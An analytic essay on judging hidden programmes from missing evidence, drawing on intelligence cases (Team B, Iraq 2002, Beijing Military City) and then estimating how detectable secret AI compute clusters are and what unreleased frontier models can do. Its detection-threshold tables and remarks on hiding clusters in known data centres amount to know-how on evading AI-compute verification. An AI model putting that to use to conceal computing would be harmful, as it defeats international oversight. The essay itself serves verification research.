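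New intelligence analysts hear a warning about this called the "invisible cat", according to Flitton's *I spy an invisible cat. Two, in fact*. The name comes from C.S. Lewis, who pointed out that a chair with an invisible cat in it would look empty, but that it would be silly to conclude that an empty-looking chair holds one. The chair would indeed look empty, so d is zero, and looking at it doesn't change the probability of a cat, which was tiny to begin with.

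Anyone who claims that a programme would leave no trace cannot also cite apparent traces as evidence for it, because if d is zero, every apparent trace is a false alarm. An assessor who attributes an empty site to good concealment and later cites a suspicious tunnel as confirmation is using two different values of d.

### Several sources

If several searches would fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that they all miss a programme is the product of their separate chances of missing it. Suppose satellite photographs, trade records and informants each have a 0.4 probability of revealing a programme that exists. The chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. If all three find nothing, these poor sources together lower a 30 per cent prior to between 8 and 9 per cent, nearly as far as one good source with a d of 0.8 would.

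But a single deception can fool every source. Suppose half of all secret programmes have a cover story good enough to do this, and each source has a 0.8 probability of noticing any given programme in the other half. Each source alone still has a d of 0.4, but together they miss slightly over half of all programmes, so the probability falls only to about 18 per cent. Adding more sources hardly helps if the same cover story fools them too, so the forecaster needs a source it wasn't designed to fool.

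Repeating a search with the same method may not find what the first search missed. If a satellite missed a site because it is underground, next month's photograph will probably miss it too.

Positive reports can share an origin as well. In November 2024 Axios quoted unnamed American and Israeli officials who claimed that an Israeli air strike had destroyed an active, top-secret Iranian nuclear weapons research facility. The site was at Parchin, where Iran had reportedly shut down such work in 2004, and Israel's prime minister said it wasn't secret. Flitton objects that people took the attack as proof of the secret work. The attack shows that Israel thought the building worth bombing, but the officials' claim and the decision to attack probably came from the same Israeli intelligence, so a forecaster shouldn't count them as two pieces of evidence.

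### Team B and the missing submarine detectors

In 1976 the director of central intelligence, George H. W. Bush, let a group of outsiders, who became known as Team B, examine the same Soviet data as the government's own analysts. The group's report, the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), states that the organisers chose members for their gloomier view of the Soviet threat. Team B had twelve weeks, and said it would concentrate on what the Soviets were striving for, "without trying to assess their chances of success".

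One chapter was about anti-submarine warfare. American missile submarines were hard to find in the open ocean, so they could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. The usual way to find a submarine is to listen for it, and the Soviets were behind in this. They had therefore put a large effort into researching other methods, such as detecting a submarine's magnetism or the disturbance it leaves in the water. The government's 1975 estimate gave them "little potential" for success within ten years.

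Team B disagreed. It argued that the Soviets had made a major commitment to this research in the mid-1960s and spent heavily on it since, which made the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand". It suggested this could mean that the Soviets had already deployed some systems and would soon deploy more.

Suppose Team B thought, from the money and effort alone, that there was an 80 per cent chance of a deployed system by 1976, and that American intelligence had a 50 per cent chance of noticing such a system, perhaps because Soviet ships kept turning up wherever American submarines were. Seeing no sign of one should have lowered Team B's estimate to 67 per cent. Team B could still have thought a hidden system more likely than not, but only because its initial estimate was so high. The lack of any sign was evidence against its view, yet Team B presented it as a reason to suspect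 that the system existed. That argument would work only if signs of a system were more likely to appear when the Soviets didn't have one than when they did, and Team B gave no reason to believe that.

A simpler explanation was that the research hadn't worked. Team B had set aside the Soviets' chances of success, but it needed an estimate of those chances to judge whether the lack of a system was strange.

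Team B's other criticisms were better. The evidence of Soviet research was real, and the official estimates themselves admitted that American knowledge of it was seriously deficient. If American knowledge was that poor, d was low, and a confident negative forecast for ten years ahead was hard to justify. Team B suspected that the people who wrote the estimate wanted to protect the American submarine programme. It asked for a review by scientists with no stake in the answer, using evidence the Navy kept to itself. It also mentioned that American engineers had doubled the range of one magnetic detector to a mile or more, though that is still very short in an ocean. Its final claim, that the probability of Soviet success was not zero, is surely right, but it is much weaker than the claim that some systems might already be at sea.

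The Soviets claimed to have tracked their own nuclear submarines by some effects of radiation, according to Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020), so limited equipment of this kind may well have existed. But no public evidence shows that they could reliably find American missile submarines in the open ocean. Hackaday also mentions that the CIA had no evidence of Soviet detection of antineutrinos from submarine reactors but did not rule it out. That position is reasonable as long as nobody takes it to mean that such detection was likely, since antineutrinos are extremely hard to detect.

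Team B also argued more generally for relying less on technical data. It accused American analysts of mirror imaging, or assuming that the Soviets thought like Americans, when they interpreted "hard" data from satellites and sensors. It also accused them of neglecting "soft" data such as Soviet military doctrine. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints part of the report with an introduction that praises it for exposing such errors and argues that some persist in American assessments today. Team B's criticism is sound if the question is what the Soviets wanted, but doctrine is much weaker evidence of whether a magnetic sensor works.

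Inferring an unseen weapon from ability and motive sometimes works. In the 1960s the anti-submarine panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee reported that Soviet submarines were relatively noisy, apart from the newest classes, about which little was known. The panel still found it hard to believe that the Soviets weren't developing quieter ones, since they had the technical ability and surely knew that noise was a weakness. The Soviets eventually caught up, and Cote, in *The Third Battle*, calls 1980 to 1990 a period of "acoustic parity". The panel had good reason for a high prior because the United States had already built quiet submarines, so the panel knew it could be done. It also claimed only that development might be under way, and it did not use the lack of evidence as support.

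### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. American forces invaded the following March and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", as quoted by the Arms Control Association.

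Before the autumn of 2002 the analysts had an excuse for discounting the lack of evidence. The WMD Commission described a ruthless Iraqi security system and sophisticated efforts to deceive foreign intelligence services. The United States had no embassy or other official presence in the country, so d, its chance of finding evidence if the weapons existed, was low. Iraq had also used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden a nuclear programme before the 1991 war. If an analyst began with a probability of 80 per cent and a d of 0.2, finding nothing would have lowered the probability only to 76 per cent.

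But the prior was out of date. The CIA reviewed its mistakes in a 2006 paper, *Misreading Intentions*, which the National Security Archive later published. According to the passage quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012), analysts "did not spend adequate time examining the premise" that Iraq had changed its behaviour, and Iraq's statements by the end of 1995 were mostly accurate. Time summarised the CIA's explanation more bluntly, writing that Saddam Hussein used to lie about having such weapons, so the agency believed he was still lying.

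Many analysts not only discounted the absence of evidence but also treated behaviour consistent with Iraq's innocence as proof of guilt. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the United Nations about an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander ordered another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. Powell took this as evidence that Iraq was obstructing the inspectors. A later Pentagon study concluded that he had misread it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*. Iraq was by then trying to cooperate, but because of Saddam's record, its efforts looked like concealment.

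We would expect a government hiding weapons to order a phrase deleted, but we would expect the same of a government afraid of being accused of having them. LobeLog's *Declassified CIA Document says Reasons for Iraqi deception about WMDs were misread* makes the same point about the inspections of the 1990s, when Iraqi officials often acted as if they were hiding something even though they were not. If 90 per cent of governments with weapons would behave this way, and 80 per cent of equally nervous governments without weapons would too, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1.

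UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections before the invasion, some at sites suggested by American intelligence, but found no stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. This was a much better search. If the inspectors had a d of 0.7, finding nothing should have lowered the analyst's estimate from 76 per cent to 49, about an even chance. The fall should have been larger for nuclear weapons, because a nuclear programme needs big buildings and unusual equipment, while even careful inspectors might miss a small biological laboratory.

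The agencies' judgements hardly changed. According to *The Washington Post*'s account of the commission's findings, quoted in The American Conservative's *Incompetently or Dishonestly, Iraq Evidence Was Skewed*, analysts accepted evidence of weapons at face value and dismissed counter-evidence as skilful Iraqi deception. That amounts to setting d at zero whatever the inspectors did.

The agencies also had positive evidence, but less of it than they thought. Nearly all their information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Reports based on his account did not corroborate one another, however many there were. The commission concluded that the analysts had honestly believed their assessments and "were simply wrong".

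The WMD Commission found no sign that analysts had distorted the evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) thought this finding was too kind, and pointed to the commission's own account of two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. An agency that reassigns analysts who raise doubts will raise more false alarms, even if the remaining analysts are honest.

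The question the analysts were answering may have contributed to their error. *What AI Can*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the 2002 estimate set out the evidence that Iraq had weapons, when it should have assessed how confident anyone could be that Iraq had them. A list of evidence for weapons would not include a search that found nothing.

After the invasion of Iraq, concealment could no longer explain the lack of evidence. Pollack's *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* reports that David Kay, who advised the American search teams, said everyone who went in had expected deployed weapons to be easier to find. The searchers could now go where they liked and question Iraqi scientists, so d was high, and their failure to find weapons became strong evidence that there were none.

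### Beijing Military City

China is building a military complex about 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing that is roughly ten times the size of the Pentagon. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests that the complex could hide a data centre for training AGI.

His case rests on how well the site would suit the purpose. It covers about 1,500 acres and has room to expand, and its military role would explain heavy security and underground construction. One large site would also avoid the delays of sending data between distant ones. A nearby lake could cool the machines and partly mask their heat.

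Webster reports finding no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there in his "preliminary, non-specialist review". He adds that a Communist Party committed to a covert AGI programme would try to conceal the evidence.

By Webster's own description, his review had a low d, meaning it had little chance of finding evidence of a secret AGI campus even if the site was one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance that China has such a campus anywhere, and a 10 per cent chance that, if it does, the campus is at this site. The claim then starts at 1 per cent. If d was 0.2, Webster's failure to find anything lowers it only to 0.8 per cent, so the review is only weak evidence against the claim. His remark about concealment doesn't support the claim either, because it would be equally true of every other large, guarded site in China.

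Readers can reasonably dispute the prior, since they disagree about whether China is racing to AGI. But even if the chance of a secret campus somewhere were 30 per cent, the claim about this site would start at only 3 per cent. The Chinese state could also want AGI without wanting a giant data centre. BIGAI, the Beijing AGI institute, has chosen not to build very large language models, according to CSET.

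One of Webster's comparisons is misleading. He says the complex is far bigger than Meta's planned 92-acre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, but 92 acres is roughly the floor space Meta announced, about four million square feet. The campus's land covers about 2,250 acres, more than the whole of Beijing Military City.

The complex also has a more ordinary explanation. Dennis Wilder, a former head of China analysis at the CIA, told the *Financial Times* that photographs showed deep excavations for bunkers to protect China's leaders in a nuclear war, as Al Jazeera recounted in May 2026. Bunkers would explain the tunnels and the security at least as well as a data centre would. But nobody has verified the site's purpose, and a former government imagery analyst who saw several possible underground facilities said he needed more information, according to Next Wave Wire's *Satellite Photos Renew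 Scrutiny of China’s ‘Military City’* (2026).

Webster claims only that the complex *may* provide cover. He accepts that it is probably a command centre and says a data centre could share the site. To his credit, he also reports that his search found nothing and admits that he is not a specialist. The post is useful as a suggestion about where specialists should look. A proper search for the power supply and cooling that so many chips would need could have a much higher d, and finding nothing would then be meaningful evidence against a data centre there.

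### "Behind the curtain"

In May 2025, Michael Kuiken, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said he thought China was doing better in AI than Americans believed, and added, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." According to The Washington Times (2025), he said that Americans "should assume that at all times" and cited DeepSeek's sudden gains earlier that year as a lesson.

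On one reading, Kuiken is almost certainly right. AI companies test new models before releasing them, so the best model in any country is usually one the public hasn't seen. But this is true of both American and Chinese companies, so it doesn't show who is ahead. Kuiken's remark is interesting only if the hidden models are much better than the released ones.

DeepSeek's success supports the first half of his claim better than the second. It surprised many Americans, which suggests they were poor at noticing Chinese progress. CSET likewise concluded that the United States and its allies lacked the means to follow Chinese AI in enough detail. That is a good reason to set d low and not to be reassured by silence. But DeepSeek had published its earlier models and technical papers describing them, and it released R1 for anyone to download, so the Americans who were surprised had mostly overlooked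 public work.

Computing power puts a rough limit on what could be hidden. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power and China 15 per cent, according to OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower*. That makes a large hidden Chinese lead less likely, though 15 per cent could still train a very capable model if enough of it were in one place. The estimate might also miss chips that China has hidden.

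Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese laboratory has an unreleased model a full year ahead of anything it has published. If a search with a 30 per cent chance of detecting such a model finds nothing, the probability falls to about 15 per cent. If the search had only a 5 per cent chance of detecting it, the probability stays just above 19 per cent. Kuiken can fairly argue that American monitoring is closer to the second case. But that doesn't justify an assumption that holds "at all times", because the forecast would then stay the same even if the monitoring became excellent and still found nothing.

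Perhaps he meant only that the government should plan for a hidden Chinese lead, which can be sensible even if the lead is unlikely. But he also dismissed fears of setting off an arms race, arguing that one was already under way, and wanted the country to keep "pouring resources" into the competition. Whether a possible hidden lead justifies that spending depends on how likely it is, and his assumption doesn't establish that.

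## The traces a large AI programme leaves

A search that finds nothing is more reassuring the more likely it was to detect a hidden AI programme, and that likelihood depends above all on the programme's size. A few researchers with eight AI chips could work in an ordinary office, whereas a site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city and gives off nearly all of it as heat.

The sizes in the table below are in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. In Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a chip that performs 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The sizes are rough and assume that nobody is trying very hard to hide.

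| Trace | What outsiders can notice | Who can notice it | Size at which it shows | What looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales that match no known owner | Chipmakers, market analysts | Hundreds of thousands | Small cloud companies, chips in transit |
| Purchases | Diverted shipments, online listings, customs records that disagree | Prosecutors, journalists, customs officials | Thousands | Smuggling for ordinary business |
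| Buildings | New halls, substations, backup generators | Anyone who buys satellite photographs | About 10,000 | Commercial data centres |
| Cooling | Rows of cooling towers on a small building | Anyone who buys satellite photographs | About 10,000 | Factories, large hospitals |
| Power | A heavy load that hardly changes overnight | Electricity companies, the host government | About 10,000 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters |
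| Staff | Specialists who change jobs or stop publishing | Colleagues, recruiters, intelligence agencies | Depends on people, not chips | Secretive start-ups, routine defence work |
| Leaks | Documents and first-hand accounts | Journalists, intelligence agencies | Any, but likelier with more insiders | Rumours and boasts |

### Counting the chips

TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Because so few companies can make AI chips, an analyst can estimate how many exist, subtract those with known owners, and treat the remainder as the most that anyone could be hiding.

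*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch's figures to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which is their approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

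The chip count sets a very loose limit, since it rules out little more than a secret cluster bigger than any public one. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts that at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, so Colossus 2 must have nearly 1.2 million.

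The step from 4.5 million to one million is a judgement, though a plausible one. Epoch's "other" owners include the cloud company CoreWeave, whose 850 megawatts of data centres could run roughly 650,000 H100s. They also include dozens of smaller cloud companies and some national laboratories.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. The units are probably H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. In April, Epoch AI removed about a million H100-equivalents that it had counted twice (*Changelog*, 2026). It gives this as around 5 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The double counting had inflated the "other" category, and it was as large as Koopmanschap and Barten's entire remainder.

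Chips can also be missing for ordinary reasons. Epoch counts a chip when its maker delivers it, often to a company that assembles servers, and the chip may not be running until months later. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips, twice as many as in the previous quarter. A million H100-equivalents could easily be delivered but not yet running, and with shipments growing this fast, any fixed limit on missing chips will soon be out of date.

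The most serious problem is that an assessor cannot tell from a chip's owner where the chip is or who is using it. Epoch credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, not to the tenant. Its figure for China covers sales to Chinese companies, but the Chinese government could use those companies' chips. The limit of a million therefore applies only to a programme that uses chips without a known owner.

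The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, is more optimistic that chips can be counted if governments cooperate. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the group's estimate that the United States and China together could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be about 300,000. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate that, before a deal between the two countries, China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's computing power without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents today. Even on these assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 could be missed.

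### Purchases

The United States bans the sale of the best AI chips to China, so smuggling is the closest thing to a real test of whether outsiders notice missing chips. Drawing on indictments and press investigations, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that were allegedly diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Two cases account for most of them. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

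Epoch estimates that the true total was about 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It assumed that outsiders detect 10 to 80 per cent of smuggling, with a median of 25, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A second calculation, from the number of Chinese dealers and their typical sales, gave a similar total, which lends the assumption some support, but both calculations have very wide margins.

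Smaller purchases leave traces too. One broker's order, which Epoch counts as 2,400 chips, was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch still lists those chips as diverted. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it warned that the data were probably unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but some of it may come from differences in how the two customs services record goods in transit.

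These cases probably make a state programme look easier to detect than it would be. Reselling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and talk to reporters, whereas a secret laboratory would have no reason to do either.

Epoch estimates that 660,000 chips were smuggled into China. Adding these to the 1.12 million already attributed to China gives nearly 1.8 million, or about 9 per cent of the world total. Epoch's separate estimate from customs records is about 10 per cent. China therefore has enough chips for about seventeen clusters of 100,000, although most of the chips are presumably serving ordinary customers.

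### Buildings and cooling

Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre in a photograph. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, the size of a large supermarket, but gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that removing that much heat normally takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

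A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 fits into a twelve-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units.

The evidence for a threshold of about 10,000 comes from a single test. Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. But recognising a data centre in a photograph already chosen is easier than finding one in a whole country. At three per cent, a million small buildings would include 30,000 with cooling towers, so an analyst searching for the towers would need other clues to shorten the list. However, Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may have better methods than a public classifier.

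### Power

A site with 100,000 H100s would need roughly 130 megawatts. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips together could draw 70 megawatts, and Epoch estimates that a whole data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips. The total would be 140 megawatts with every chip at full power, and somewhat less in ordinary use.

The amount of power a programme needs depends heavily on which chips it has, as a comparison with two known sites shows. The Omaha figures come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. Power here means the electricity supplied to the computers, excluding cooling.

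| Site | H100-equivalents | Power for computers | Power for 100,000 at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW | 210 MW |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 199,000 | 237 MW | 119 MW |
| Google Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 904,000 | 395 MW | 44 MW |

A hidden Chinese cluster that used Huawei's chips would need far more electricity than one that used smuggled Nvidia chips, which would make it easier to detect. But its chips would be harder to count from abroad, because they would never cross a border.

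An electricity company would certainly notice a new load of 130 megawatts, but might not find it suspicious. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 megawatts, and the largest reach 500. Smelters and chip factories also run day and night. A 10-megawatt load would resemble those of hundreds of ordinary data centres, and a 100-kilowatt load would resemble those of millions of American businesses. Foreign assessors usually can't see the electricity company's records, and a site with its own generators won't appear in them.

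Photographs and power records can each catch some of what the other misses, but they are less independent than Koopmanschap and Barten assume. An analyst who mistakes a data centre for a smelter will expect it to draw a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, so neither trace would alert the analyst to the mistake.

### What satellite tracking has found and missed

Epoch's public database shows how much outsiders can find when owners are not hiding their data centres. At its launch in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, which Epoch rounded to 15 per cent. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of global AI computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the older 15 per cent to the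 later total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. TechSpot misread the 15 per cent as the share of computing power in sites so obscure that nobody had mentioned them.

Epoch's coverage nearly tripled, from 15 to 44 per cent, because its researchers studied more sites. Much of the remainder is in data centres they have not yet examined, so neither figure is a detection probability. The success rate for the sites they have examined would also be a misleading estimate of that probability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding candidates through news, satellite photographs and earlier research, then looking for permits and company documents. A secret site would have no press release and perhaps no public permit, so researchers would have to rely almost entirely on the photographs.

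Photographs can show whether a site is running and roughly how much power it uses. Coloured streaks over the cooling fans of one building at Horinger showed that the fans were turning, which was part of why Epoch AI judged the building to be operating. Epoch's researchers estimate a site's power by counting and measuring its fans, but the true figure can be half or double their estimate, depending on how fast the fans spin. A site they put at 130 megawatts might use as little as 65 or as much as 260.

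Outsiders can't easily check how often such readings are wrong. The Federation of American Scientists complains that Epoch's published method does not explain how to interpret the images, and a rival model by the research firm SemiAnalysis is available only to paying clients.

### Staff and leaks

A secret programme also needs people who know how to build a frontier model. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of relevant researchers, though the count ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included. In a profession that small, colleagues would notice if fifty well-known specialists all left for an unknown institute, but they might not know whether it was building an AI weapon or a better translation program.

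The chance of a leak rises with the number of people who understand what they are working on. Suppose each has an independent one in a thousand chance of revealing the programme in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is then about 10 per cent with 100 such people and 63 per cent with 1,000. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, but most of them knew only their own task. A leak may also reach one government and nobody else. Soviet spies learned a great deal about the project, while the American public knew almost nothing about it until August 1945.

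*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) rates human sources above satellites. It counts whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence among its six main ways of verifying an agreement and treats satellite images as a supplement, but it calls the effectiveness of the first three unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie without being caught. Scher cites the American financial regulator's reward scheme, which has paid whistleblowers more than two billion dollars since 2010. That is encouraging, but the evidence is about bankers in a country with legal protections, and a researcher at a military institute in an authoritarian state would have much more to lose.

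### The nuclear record

IAEA inspectors have looked for hidden nuclear work for decades, with much more success at declared sites than elsewhere. Before the 1991 war, they regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a large enrichment programme they did not know about. In 1992, samples from North Korea's declared site at Yongbyon showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. An Iranian exile group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and American, British and French leaders revealed another at Fordow in 2009. Neither plant was enriching uranium when it was exposed.

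Informants and intelligence agencies, rather than routine inspections, exposed Iran's undeclared plants, and did so in time for other governments to react. This is a fairly good record for large industrial sites, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from it without knowing how many sites are still hidden.

AI would be harder to monitor than uranium enrichment in most respects, although it would help that so few factories can make the chips. Enrichment leaves uranium particles that an inspector can collect on a cotton swab years later, and very few civilian businesses have a use for highly enriched uranium. A training run produces a file and leaves no comparable trace in the building. Within a month, the chips that trained a dangerous model can be used for ordinary commercial work, such as recommending films, or moved to another city.

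Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. They also expect better distributed training methods to let many sites work as one, so inspectors might have to worry about sites with only 5,000 chips. Tracking works best for chips that have not yet been made. For the millions already sold, inspectors would have to start with owners' declarations and the kind of incomplete count Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

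### Known buildings and shrinking programmes

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner is training there. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this "speculative", even though the site is in the United States and has public regulatory filings. The most distinctive data traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building, where outsiders can't see it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably classify the work from power readings if a capable state wanted to mislead them. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared work in a known data centre as a separate problem from a hidden data centre. Undeclared work may be the more important problem, because a government with access to a site like Omaha could run a secret project there without adding chips or buildings that outsiders might notice.

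Assessors also need to find increasingly small programmes. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that trend continued, a capability that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today would take 10,000 in a little over two years and 1,000 in about four and a half. Chips are becoming more efficient too. At the efficiency Epoch projects for Omaha in late 2028, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 4.4 megawatts, less than half the threshold in Clymer's test.

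Efficiency improvements reduce the computing needed to reach a fixed capability, but an actor that wanted to lead the world would still need a very large site, because its competitors would be using the same improvements on bigger clusters. Research is easier to hide than a full training run. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and he considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips to test its ideas at scale.

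### Detection probabilities by size

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody hid them. They think that if a state did hide its facilities, no one could rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though those near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They do not give probabilities.

Each figure below is a judgement of the chance that a capable foreign intelligence service would identify a deliberately hidden site as a probable AI data centre within the site's first year of operation.

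| H100-equivalents | Chips and purchases | Buildings, cooling and power | Staff and leaks | Combined, if the failures are unrelated | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25% | 50% | 30% | 74% | 50–85% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 20% | 15% | 39% | 15–45% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 2–10% |

The 25 per cent for chips is Epoch's median for smuggling. The figure for buildings is 50 per cent because a 130-megawatt site is easy to see but also easy to mistake for something else. The figures for staff assume that about 350, 160 and 50 people know the purpose of the work, and that each has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it during the year. Most of each range lies below the combined figure because one good cover story could defeat several kinds of search at once.

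Researchers with only public sources would be less likely to notice the programme, with a chance of perhaps 20 to 50 per cent at 100,000 H100-equivalents and under 10 per cent at 10,000. If the programme used part of a publicly known data centre, even an intelligence service would have to rely almost entirely on staff and leaks, and its chance of noticing might be 5 to 30 per cent regardless of the number of chips.

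## Estimating capabilities that have not been shown

It is public knowledge that the largest AI laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and their Chinese competitors, are training models. The open question is what the best system inside each laboratory can do today.

### The release-delay estimate

Since companies test their models before releasing them, the best public result comes from a system that is already some months old. An assessor can estimate that delay, multiply it by the speed at which public results have been improving, and add the product to the latest public score:

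unreleased score = best public score + points gained per year × months of delay ÷ 12

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a convenient scale for this. No single test suits both weak and strong models, because weak models score near zero on hard tests and strong models get nearly full marks on easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the index's statistical method, which uses results from many tests to put all the models on one scale. The method ignores release dates, so it does not assume newer models are better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 by definition, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

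Epoch AI finds that the best public score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated about 15 points a year since April 2024. At either rate, a four-month delay corresponds to about five points, roughly the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released four months later.

The delay is harder to estimate. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, write only that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend "months" inside the company before release. Part of the delay is public for o3, which OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The best public model on the day of the announcement was o1, with 142.7 points. The formula predicts a gain of 4.5 points over those 117 days, and o3 scored 4.4 points more than o1. The fit is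 partly luck, since the released o3 was not identical to the announced one.

The formula also needs a correction if the best public model has been out for a while. On 13 August 2026 that model was Claude Fable 5, with 162.5 points. Adding four months of progress gives about 167. But Fable 5 had been public since 9 June, and the laboratories had presumably kept working, so the assessor should add another two and a half points, for a total of nearly 170. Starting instead from Epoch AI's trend line for that day gives 169.

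This estimate needs a wide range. The 90 per cent interval for Fable 5's score is 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than the five-point adjustment. The delay could plausibly be anything from one month, which would add about one point, to nine months, which would add more than ten. If errors in the trend and in the delay are unrelated, a reasonable 90 per cent range for the best unreleased system that August is roughly 164 to 177, where the low end would mean that the laboratories had almost nothing better than the public did.

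### Checking it against later releases

If laboratories hold back their best models for about four months, the best public score should rise by about five points in that time. Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check.

| Date of estimate | Best public score | Estimate of best unreleased score | Best public score four months later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | 142.7 | 147.3 | 147.1 | 0.3 too high |
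| 1 May 2025 | 147.1 | 151.7 | 150.0 | 1.7 too high |
| 1 September 2025 | 150.0 | 154.7 | 155.1 | 0.4 too low |
| 1 January 2026 | 155.1 | 159.7 | 161.7 | 2.0 too low |
| 1 April 2026 | 158.6 | 163.2 | 162.5 | 0.7 too high |

The errors are small, but this is an easy test to pass because the rate of 14 points a year comes from the same scores. The table also covers only the models that companies released, which may not be their best. The fit would be just as close if a company had withheld a stronger model.

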